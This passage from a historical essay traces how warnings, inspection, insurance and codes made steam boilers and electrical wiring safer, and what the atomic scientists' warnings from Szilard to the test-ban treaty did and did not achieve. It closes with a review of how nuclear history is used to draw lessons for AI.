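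Higher-pressure steam gets the same force out of a smaller piston. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry, adds that Trevithick's design needed no cooling water, was light enough to drive a carriage, and did not infringe Watt's patent. It could also save fuel. Trevithick claimed that one of his engines raised 14 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal, while a Boulton and Watt engine with a much larger cylinder had raised no more than 10 million.

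But steam presses on the boiler as hard as it presses on the piston. In a cylindrical boiler, the pull on the metal equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the wall. Ten times the pressure means ten times the pull, unless the maker uses thicker plates or a narrower boiler. The water is also well above its normal boiling point, and only the pressure keeps it liquid. If the wall tears, some of the water turns to steam at once, and the expanding steam blows the boiler apart.

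A boiler can burst at its ordinary working pressure too. Rust thins the plates, and if the water level drops too low, the fire heats bare metal until it weakens. Operators increased the danger by disabling the safety valve, which releases steam when the pressure gets too high. In *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, Bartrip (1980) writes that it was not unusual for them to put bricks on the valve to raise the pressure. He also describes a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

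### Watt against strong steam

Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, refused to build high-pressure engines, and rivals began selling them soon after the partners' patent expired in 1800. Watt warned the public that the engines could explode and pressed other engineers for safer designs. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist who recounts this history in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), thinks his campaign, along with some well-publicised accidents, slowed the spread of high-pressure steam in England.

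One of those accidents happened at Greenwich in 1803. The boy minding one of Trevithick's engines went off to catch eels and left a labourer in charge. The labourer saw the engine running too fast and stopped it, but left in place a spanner holding the safety valve shut. The boiler burst soon after, killing four people and throwing an iron fragment of about a quarter of a ton more than 125 yards.

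In a letter that October, Trevithick accused Boulton and Watt of doing their utmost to misreport the explosion in newspapers and private letters. He said they had written to a man who was about to put up some of his engines, claiming that they had long known about strong steam but considered it too risky to leave to careless enginemen, that Watt had invented it anyway, and that Trevithick's patent was worthless. This is a competitor's account, and the letter may have read differently. If his account is accurate, the firm was doing more than warning about accidents, because the value of Trevithick's patent has nothing to do with safety. Some local owners were already replacing Boulton and Watt engines with his.

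Despite his commercial interest, Watt correctly predicted more explosions and deaths. He was also right about careless enginemen, as the explosion at Greenwich had just shown. But his remedy was for everyone to stay with low pressure, and he couldn't make other engineers do so when their customers wanted cheaper power.

Trevithick responded by promising to fit two safety valves and a pressure gauge to each engine, and to keep the fire away from cast iron. Grace's Guide also describes his ideas for a safety valve enclosed so that nobody could add weight to it, and a lead plug in the boiler wall that would melt and release the steam if the water fell too low. These were good ideas, but nobody had the job of checking that owners fitted the devices or kept them working. In 1817, a House of Commons committee recommended regular boiler inspections on passenger steamships, but nothing came of it.

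### The steamboat acts

The problem was worse in the United States, because steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries ran on high-pressure steam and carried hundreds of people close to the boilers. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John Burke described how public outcry and expert advice gradually overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, by the economists Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), tested that account against figures for the western rivers.

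After the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour in 1824 and killed 13 people, a bill in Congress called for an inquiry into Watt's remedy, outlawing high-pressure boilers, but the bill soon failed. A ban might have prevented less harm than its supporters hoped. According to a congressional report of 1832, low-pressure boilers had injured more people up to then than high-pressure ones had. The count does not account for how many of each kind were in use, but it shows that low pressure did not guarantee safety.

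The next big disaster was an 1830 explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis, which killed about 60 people. In response, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. It was probably the first federal grant for scientific research. Over the next few years, the institute's team ran careful experiments and blew up boilers in a quarry. Many people believed that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Trevithick had ended his letter about Greenwich by asking whether gas could have burst his engine. The team proved that the water did not break down, and that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew about it.

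Congress passed its first steamboat safety act in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the death toll at 151. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* estimates that more than 300 passengers were aboard and 117 survived, which implies more than 180 deaths. The act required local federal judges to appoint inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year. It also made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

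Both parts of the act were weak. It gave inspectors no standard to apply, and their only income was a five-dollar fee from the owner of each boat they inspected, so an inspector who failed boats could expect less work. Even honest inspectors usually checked boilers only by eye, which revealed little about their strength. The threat of lawsuits also did little, because many owners had no money to pay damages and few victims sued.

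Progress in the following years came mostly from people who worked on boats. Explosions usually happened at or near a landing. This was because the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main shaft, so it stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning. Before 1852, many boats adopted a separate pump, called the "doctor", that kept the boiler supplied with water at the dock. Better glass for water gauges arrived at about the same time. In 1849 the government issued a new report on explosions, with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings, and printed 10,000 copies.

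Congress tried again in 1852. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, counts seven explosions and more than 700 deaths in the preceding eight months. That death toll seems high, because the economists' figures imply only 238 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852. Under the new law, which was much stricter, the government took over paying the inspectors, who could now order changes and license engineers and pilots.

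The most important change was a yearly test in which inspectors had to fill each high-pressure boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits during the test instead of exploding. The U.S. Congress's act of August 1852 set the working limit at 110 pounds per square inch for a new boiler 42 inches across, made of iron a quarter of an inch thick, and inspectors had to rate other boilers by that standard. By the formula above, the pull on the metal at that limit would be 9,240 pounds per square inch, about a fifth of what good wrought iron can bear. The remaining strength was a margin for rivet holes, rust and overheating. The act also required plugs of metal that melted when the boiler got too hot, a water supply that worked while the boat was stopped, and, if the inspectors thought it necessary,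 a safety valve that the crew could not touch. Trevithick had proposed a similar valve and plug about half a century earlier.

The following totals, based on the economists' estimates of accidents and travel, cover the eight years before and the eight years after each act. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Western rivers | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per million person-miles |
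|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38, before the first act | 63 | 735 | 0.25 |
| 1839–46, after the first act | 67 | 502 | 0.07 |
| 1845–52, before the second act | 103 | 1,191 | 0.10 |
| 1853–60, after the second act | 47 | 578 | 0.03 |

After allowing for the long-term trend in steamboat safety, Langlois and colleagues found that the 1852 act clearly had an effect, but they could detect none from the 1838 act. The death rate fell by about 70% after each act, but steamboat travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, and one disaster like the *Moselle* can distort several years of deaths. The researchers estimated that without the 1852 act, explosions in 1853 would have been more than four times as frequent. For 1860 the estimate was less than twice as frequent, because they assumed that boats would have kept getting safer anyway.

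They suggest that the government may have done more for safety by paying for research than by regulating. That is possible, but their statistics don't test it. The figures do support the narrower point that inspection worked once inspectors had a proper test, the power to act on the results, and an income that did not come from the people they inspected.

The new system still had faults. The Treasury introduced a safety device, the Evans patent safety guard, which *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats as a failure that working engineers resisted. According to Scientific American's *The Recent Steamboat Explosions*, inspectors could take away an engineer's licence after an accident but had no authority over the captain. The act covered only steamboats, so locomotives and factory boilers continued to explode.

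### Insurers and the boiler code

In Britain, recorded boiler explosions on land rose from two in the first decade of the nineteenth century to 483 in the 1860s, when they killed 710 people. The early records are incomplete, since they show three deaths for a decade in which the Greenwich explosion alone killed four. But Bartrip found that from about 1840 deaths grew faster than the use of steam power, so the rise was not due only to there being more engines.

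Until the 1880s, the only official inquiry into a boiler explosion was a coroner's inquest, which was held only if somebody had died. The engineer William Fairbairn complained that the juries and most of the witnesses knew nothing about boilers, and that the verdict was almost always accidental death. Owners could take that verdict as permission to carry on as before. When an Oxford jury asked for a scientific investigation in 1869, the coroner replied that he had no authority to pay for one.

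Private bodies filled much of the gap. The Manchester Steam Users' Association and the chief engineer of a boiler insurance company both campaigned for expert evidence at inquests. Insurers had to pay when a boiler burst, so it was cheaper for them to send an engineer to inspect a boiler before insuring it and refuse to cover a bad one. They also saw far more boilers than any single owner did. Edward Marten, chief engineer of an insurer in the English Midlands, published what he had learned in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), which let other engineers learn from accidents they had not seen.

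By 1905, boiler explosions killed only 14 people a year in Britain but 383 in the United States, according to Leveson's article for IEEE PSES. The United States had about twice as many people, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Leveson credits the high standards that Britain enforced in the later nineteenth century. State inspectors played little part on land, since Bartrip found that the explosions never led to regular government inspection.

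But the American figure suggests that insurance alone isn't enough. The blog post *Are you in danger from boiler explosions?* (2017) says the country's first specialist boiler insurer, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, opened in 1866. Nearly forty years later, hundreds of Americans were still dying in boiler explosions each year. Voluntary insurance tends to attract careful owners and miss the worst boilers, whose owners don't want an inspector to see them. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* had already called for rigid inspection enforced by law in 1869.

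In 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. According to Design World, a trade magazine for engineers, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers then drew up rules that became Massachusetts law in 1908. The society had published a code for testing boilers in 1884, and in 1914 it published the first edition of its Boiler Code, a common standard that other states could adopt. Manufacturers objected that the government was interfering in a private matter, much as steamboat owners had argued in the 1830s.

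### Edison against alternating current

Edison's company supplied direct current, which flows in one direction, at no more than 220 volts. His main rival, George Westinghouse, sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, and sent it through the streets at 1,000 volts or more. In the late 1880s, Edison's side attacked the rival system in print, beginning with the 83-page pamphlet *A warning from the Edison Electric Light Co*.

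In October 1889, a lineman named John Feeks died among New York's overhead wires in front of thousands of people. Three days later, the editor of the *North American Review* telegraphed Edison to ask for an article. Edison's copy of the telegrams shows that the editor wanted it quickly, because the public would soon forget too much about the accident to give full weight to "even your word". The magazine paid Edison $100.

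In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889), Edison wrote that high-voltage currents had caused nearly a hundred recorded deaths. Most of the victims worked for electric-light and telegraph companies, but fallen wires had also killed pedestrians. He explained that air, gas and moisture break down insulation, so wires that were safe when new would become deadly. A high-voltage wire that touched a telephone wire could also carry the danger into people's houses. He was right about all of this. He was also right that alternating current tends to be more dangerous than direct current at the same voltage, and can make a victim's hand clamp onto a wire and stay there.

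But he exaggerated too. He wrote that alternating current at the voltages then used for lighting would instantly kill any living body, although people sometimes survive such shocks. He insisted that burying the wires would only increase the danger, yet cities buried them and engineers developed insulation that lasted. He said he could hardly name a safe voltage for alternating current. Today most homes in the world use it at 100 to 240 volts, which can still kill but rarely does in a properly wired house.

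Edison's proposed rules would have suited his own company. He wanted to limit direct current to 600 or 700 volts, about three times what his system used, and would have liked to ban alternating current completely. "They are as unnecessary as they are dangerous," he wrote of alternating currents. He answered the charge of self-interest by pointing out that his company had bought the patents for a complete alternating current system, and that he had formally objected and persuaded it not to sell the system. This is decent evidence that he believed what he said, but having built a business on direct current may still have affected his judgement.

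Some officials agreed with Edison. The New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It* reported that the president of the city's Board of Health wanted an ordinance limiting the strength of currents, backed by inspection. One of Edison's opponents, the British engineer Sebastian de Ferranti, co-wrote a long reply for the journal *Engineering*. Ferranti was building a very high-voltage alternating-current station in London and, like Edison, had a system to sell.

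The warnings failed to stop alternating current because it was much cheaper to transmit over long distances. Electrical power is voltage times current, but the heat lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, a supplier can send the same power with a tenth of the current and lose a hundredth as much in the same wire. A transformer can raise the voltage of alternating current for transmission and lower it again for the customer. Nobody in the 1880s had an equally simple way to do that with direct current.

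Edison knew that lower voltages cost more, but he dismissed the expense. He calculated that dividing a 2,000-volt circuit of forty street lamps into four 500-volt circuits would take two and a half times as much copper, and called this a question "simply of investment". He also proposed building more power stations near customers, on expensive city land. That was reasonable in a crowded part of Manhattan, but it could leave small towns with no electricity at all. In 1896, alternating current from Niagara Falls reached Buffalo, about twenty miles away. Sending power that far at Edison's voltages would have been prohibitively expensive.

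Elihu Thomson, another inventor with an electrical company, also thought high-voltage current was too dangerous, but he tried to make it safer. Leveson writes that Thomson developed safety devices and argued that companies with the best ones would have an advantage over competitors. One of his ideas was to connect the household side of a transformer to the earth, so that if high-voltage current leaked through, it would flow into the ground instead of through a person. In 1892 his company merged with Edison's to form General Electric, which sold alternating current.

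### Testing laboratories and the wiring code

Faulty wiring also started fires, which fire insurers paid for. In 1893, insurers in Chicago hired an electrician, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair, which Westinghouse was lighting with alternating current. The next year, with the insurers' support, he opened a laboratory to test electrical products. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which still tests appliances. Buyers and inspectors cannot judge the insulation inside a cable by looking at it, so a laboratory tests samples and lists the products that pass.

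By the mid-1890s, electrical installers in the United States faced several sets of wiring rules, and work that satisfied one could violate another. Insurers, engineers, architects and electrical companies met in 1896 to agree on a single set, and published the first National Electrical Code in 1897. The code itself had no legal force, but insurers could refuse to cover a building that didn't comply, and cities gradually wrote the code into law.

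The code allowed the currents Edison had wanted to ban and regulated how people installed them. But in his article he had also pointed out that New York already limited the pressure in steam boilers and inspected them regularly, and he had asked the city to treat electricity the same way, which was closer to what happened. Like Fleming with penicillin, he recognized a real danger but was wrong about much of the remedy, though his advice on inspection was good. The evidence that the code saved lives is weaker than the evidence for the steamboat act, because there seems to be no comparable count of electrical accidents relative to use.

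### Accidents that people could learn from

Inventors, inspectors and insurers all helped make these technologies safer. Trevithick, Thomson and many unknown mechanics invented the safety devices. Inspectors, insurers and standards committees got those devices into machines whose owners would otherwise have skipped them, and that took much longer than inventing them. Watt's and Edison's campaigns had less influence, although Watt's may have given Britain some extra time.

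The method depended on many accidents, each fairly small. In the eight years before the 1852 act, a boiler exploded on the western rivers about once a month. Each explosion killed people in one place, at a known time, and left pieces of iron for an engineer to examine. The Franklin Institute could reproduce an explosion in a quarry, and an insurer could estimate how often explosions would happen and set a price. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) attributes many decades of progress on boilers and other pressure vessels largely to learning from accidents. Thousands of people died during that time, but no single explosion threatened a whole country.

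Inspection did much less to protect workers from asbestos, even though Lucy Deane, who warned of the danger, was a British factory inspector. Asbestos kills decades after a worker breathes it in, and nothing as obvious as a burst boiler connects the death to the factory. Inspectors and insurers would have the same trouble with an AI failure that was rare, hard to trace, or happened everywhere at once.

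## What did the atomic scientists' warnings achieve?

Engineers learned from hundreds of explosions how to make boilers safe. The physicists who foresaw the atomic bomb did not expect the world to get that many chances to learn, so they tried to warn governments before the first bomb exploded. They predicted the nuclear arms race well but could not prevent it. They had smaller successes, mostly after the war, when they could speak in public.

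### Szilard's patent

In September 1933, Leo Szilard read in *The Times* that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". As Hargittai recounts in *Leo Szilard*, Szilard was waiting at a London traffic light when he realized how it might be done. If a nucleus could absorb one neutron and release two, those two would set off two more nuclei, which would release four neutrons, then eight. After about eighty doublings, the reaction could run through every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard, a Hungarian Jew who had just left Nazi Germany, immediately thought that such a reaction could be used in bombs.

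Szilard applied for a patent in 1934. Patents are normally published, but British law let inventors assign weapons patents to the government and have them kept secret. Szilard gave his to the Admiralty in 1936. Hargittai thinks he wanted to keep the idea from the public, but the historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard hoped British officials would notice the idea and pay for research. Grace also wrote a long study of Szilard for MIRI, an institute that works on AI risk, to check whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and made it safer. She concluded, according to MIRI's *New report*, that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military.

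The officials had little reason to act. In 1934 nobody knew of a nuclear reaction that behaved as Szilard needed. He planned to search for one by firing neutrons at many materials, starting with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary", and thinks the patent looks prophetic only if one ignores everything in it that was wrong. Szilard did gain a five-year head start in thinking about the problem.

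### Keeping fission secret

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons could split uranium, and he published the result almost immediately. Szilard, by then in New York, realised that this might be the reaction he had been looking for. He wanted to ask Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot, the physicists most likely to realise the same, to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer meanwhile each thought of the chain reaction independently, all within about a week.

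Szilard persuaded physicists in the United States, Britain and Denmark not to publish on chain reactions. Joliot refused, although in his 1935 Nobel lecture he had said he hoped researchers would take precautions against such reactions. In April 1939 his team reported that each split nucleus released about 3.5 neutrons. The true figure is nearer 2.5, but either is high enough for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission. Grace concluded that Joliot's paper led several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes.

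The agreement needed every capable laboratory to join, so one refusal was enough to end it. It probably couldn't have lasted long anyway, because Szilard was asking people to hide something that three of them had worked out in a week.

Szilard had more success keeping two narrower results secret. Reactors of that era needed a material to slow neutrons, and he persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work. German scientists, who had measured graphite badly, relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and whose supply the Allies could attack. In 1940 Szilard also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper on making what we now call plutonium, which is much easier to purify than bomb-grade uranium.

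How much either silence mattered is unclear. Ord points out that the Germans seem not to have noticed accurate graphite measurements that Soviet physicists published in a prominent journal, and that German scientists had understood plutonium's potential by July 1940. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

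Wellerstein thinks the habit of secrecy was Szilard's most important contribution. It began with individuals censoring themselves, spread to the physics journals, and passed to civilian officials and then to the army. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary. By 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, was using secrecy to control what scientists such as Szilard could say.

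### The letter to Roosevelt

In August 1939 Szilard got Albert Einstein to sign a letter telling President Franklin Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. There is little evidence that the letter had a large effect, although Hargittai repeats the usual account that it started the Manhattan Project.

Roosevelt responded by setting up a small committee to pay for experiments. Its chairman, Lyman Briggs, moved slowly. When British scientists sent over a report in 1941 concluding that a bomb was practical, he filed it away without showing it to his own scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and persuaded senior Americans to take the report seriously. According to Ord, the United States spent about $15 million on the project in its first three years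 and $1.8 billion in the next three. The letter hastened the bomb a little at most. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have arrived any later if Einstein had never signed. He admits this is speculative, but Grace also found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration.

Szilard proposed countering the danger of an atomic bomb by building one before Germany did. Ord considers this reasonable given what the scientists knew. Germany had started early, and it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb, so it could have afforded one. But it had driven out many of its best physicists, and its programme never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. Signs of American work also spurred the Germans on slightly. In 1947 Einstein said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing." By then it was clear that the race had also helped the Soviet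 Union, whose spies had copied much of the American work.

Inside the project, one warning did get a prompt and serious answer. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might ignite the air or the oceans and burn the whole planet. Oppenheimer took this to his superior, Arthur Compton, and the team did more calculations until even Teller agreed that it could not happen. They raised the danger before building anything, and they could test it on paper. However, secrecy meant that no outsider checked their work. Ord finds this worrying because American bomb designers made a serious error in 1954. They assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would stay inert, but it reacted, and the test, Castle Bravo, was three times as powerful as predicted.

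### The warnings before Hiroshima

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, met Winston Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating over its control before an arms race began. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. Ord believes that Bohr won Roosevelt over before Churchill blocked the plan, but Zaidi and Dafoe find in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that the meeting mainly left Roosevelt wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. The secrecy Churchill was protecting had already failed, because Soviet spies were inside the project.

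Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the scientists' main reason for building the bomb. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton told the staff of the project's Chicago laboratory about the committee's findings the next day, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Seven of them, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, wrote a reply in little more than a week.

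*The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued mostly from American self-interest. Other countries already knew the basic science, and the Soviet Union would surely find uranium on its territory, so neither secrecy nor control of ore could protect the United States for more than a few years. Having more bombs would not protect it either, because a frightened enemy might strike first, and American industry was concentrated in a few cities.

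They then argued that if countries could agree to control the bomb, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that such an agreement needed. The United States should instead demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If agreement was impossible, an arms race would begin the morning after the bomb became public. In that case, the United States should delay revealing the bomb to build up its lead, and even a demonstration might be a mistake.

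The second branch depended on the Soviet government not knowing about the bomb, but it knew from its spies. The first was harder to answer. The Interim Committee's scientific advisers, Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi, took it up within days. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and so saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They wanted the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it. Although they had just given an opinion on a military question, they also denied having any special competence in political and military matters.

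Szilard tried again with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July. He and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory asked Harry Truman, president since April, not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. The signers included well-known physicists such as Eugene Wigner, but also biologists, junior chemists, research assistants and a technician. They conceded that atomic attacks might be effective and that the country might even be forced to use them. They mainly argued that the first nation to use the bomb would set a precedent and find it harder to bring the weapon under control later.

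Truman never saw Szilard's petition, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes what happened to it. The military stopped it from circulating at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. At Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, Oppenheimer talked Teller out of collecting signatures, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Szilard gave the Chicago copy to Compton, who sent it through an army officer to Groves. Groves held it until August, and an assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret.

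Even prompt delivery would probably have changed nothing, because the decision had been made weeks earlier. Szilard wanted to prevent nuclear war throughout, but he was less consistent about how to do it than his admirers suggest. In January 1944 he had written that governments would never control uranium properly until the public had seen what an atomic bomb could do in war. After the first Soviet test in 1949, he supported building an American hydrogen bomb.

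The Chicago scientists' forecast was accurate. Franck and colleagues thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949. Groves, who had access to far more secret information, usually estimated twenty years. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how he won arguments by pointing out that his opponents did not know what he knew. Szilard and two senior science officials disagreed with him during the war, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case.

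Not all of the scientists' forecasts were good. They doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. Japan announced its surrender six days after the second bomb, although the Soviet Union's entry into the war makes it hard to say how much the bombs contributed. The scientists also said an arms race was likely to lead to nuclear war, but no such war has happened. The only alternative they offered to international control was to scatter America's cities and industries, which nobody seriously tried.

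### Civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could talk to the public, and people wanted to listen. Between October and December 1945 about thirty of them went to Washington to give interviews and lobby Congress. Others founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which is still published. They first targeted an army-backed bill that would have given the military a strong role in running atomic energy. Most of the younger scientists opposed it, though Oppenheimer and other senior figures supported it.

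The younger scientists largely won. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put the laboratories and factories under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. This was the campaign's clearest success, although the scientists had allies among liberal politicians.

The campaign for civilian control also drew scientists' attention away from their government's plans for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Barton Bernstein's judgement that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy into the campaign than into examining those plans. Civilians also proved as willing as soldiers to make bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than twenty in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

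### The Baruch Plan

The scientists did help write the most ambitious plan for international control. In early 1946 the State Department asked a group of consultants for a proposal, and Oppenheimer, the only one who understood the physics well, drafted most of it. The result was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, named after the two officials in charge.

Oppenheimer and his colleagues did not believe inspectors could police national atomic industries. A country that is allowed to enrich uranium for power stations can divert some to weapons, and inspectors would have to detect the diversion. So they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single country would end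 up with all of them if the system collapsed.

The plan would have let countries run power stations on "denatured" fuel, in the belief that this fuel would be very hard to turn into a bomb. The Franck Report had mentioned the same idea. Other scientists soon criticised it, and it never worked as hoped. The plan also did not specify what would happen to existing bombs.

Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan, so he changed it. He added swift punishment for violators, which the great powers could not veto, and left mining to private companies. He also wanted Soviet uranium surveyed before the United States gave up anything. On 14 June 1946 he told delegates, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams,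 2005).

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with the United States destroying its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. He also proposed keeping the veto. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it.

Baruch's changes made the plan easier to reject. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, complained at the time that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. But Zaidi and Dafoe argue that a better plan would have failed too. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed secrets that Stalin considered vital. He had committed to building a bomb by August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain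 Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials trusted Groves's estimate and saw no urgent need for a deal. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

This seems right, though Zaidi and Dafoe had much less evidence about the Soviet side, and they warn that a single case proves little. If they are right, the scientists failed for reasons other than poor arguments. Within a year of the atomic bomb's first use, the scientists had persuaded the only government that had the bomb to offer, at least officially, to give it up. But they had no say in who would negotiate, and Baruch's appointment surprised them. By 1947 Oppenheimer himself was urging the United States to pull out of the talks.

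### The treaties that followed

Governments later agreed to a more limited measure, a partial ban on nuclear tests. Fallout from Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test, had sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists publicised the radioactive strontium that tests were leaving in milk and children's teeth, and in 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

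The ban avoided the dispute over inspections that had defeated the Baruch Plan, because a country can detect an explosion in the air from thousands of miles away. The three governments could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those tests out of the ban and continued them. Scientists deserve much credit for the ban, both for the evidence about fallout and for the detection methods, which they had begun developing in the 1940s. The fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 also helped.

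The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their bombs for the time being, while other members promised not to build any and accepted inspections. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. On that account, the scientists' warnings mattered less than the arms race they had warned about. Still, the treaty has done better than many people expected. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within about a decade, but today there are nine. Disarmament has gone less well. Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, told fellow physicists that the number of nuclear weapons was rising for the first time since the end of the Cold War.

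### What speaking out cost

Groves looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the Espionage Act, and found none. The less famous signers of the petition had less protection. Officials later drew up lists that sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the lists were for retaliation. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few of the signers worked on weapons after the war, many because they could not get security clearance and others by choice.

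Oppenheimer had opposed both the demonstration and the petition, but in 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered one anyway. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and the following spring it held a hearing on his past Communist associations, his lies to security officers during the war and his resistance to the hydrogen bomb. The hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against him, and the commissioners confirmed the decision by four to one, a day before his clearance was due to expire. The decision ended his career as a government adviser. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled it because the commission had broken its own rules.

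The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that scientists had fought to create, revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. His advice on the hydrogen bomb was not the only charge, and he had lied to security officers. But other scientists could see what might happen to an adviser who gave unwelcome advice.

Alvin Weinberg's case is less famous but may be more relevant to people who build commercial products. He helped invent the water-cooled reactor that most nuclear power stations use, and he directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 1955. He believed in nuclear power, but as companies built much larger reactors in the 1960s, he worried that a reactor that lost its cooling water might melt and break through its containment structure. He pressed for more safety research. He later recalled that Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman, told him that if he was so concerned about safety,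 it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post in 1973, though probably not only because of his safety concerns, since he had also been promoting a different type of reactor from the one the commission favoured.

Six years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and about half its core melted. The containment held. Weinberg had been right that such accidents could happen, though this one was less severe than the disaster he feared. By then Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

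### Is the bomb a useful comparison for AI?

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that researchers use the comparison in several ways that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike, although some likeness helps. Some borrow concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutually assured destruction to suggest that rival states could deter each other from racing to build superintelligent AI by threatening to sabotage the computers involved. Others look for mistakes to avoid. Ord concludes from Soviet spying that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because they cannot count on keeping their lead. A third group uses the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to show that governments have seriously considered drastic measures before. Researchers also learn from comparisons that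 fail. Many have asked whether AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and have learned that software is much harder to inspect than uranium.

This is persuasive up to a point, but Hatz's choice of studies favours it. She included only studies that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and left out those that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case in detail. Researchers who thought the comparison worthless would seldom have written a study that qualified. Her review shows that the comparison produces ideas, but doesn't show whether they are good.

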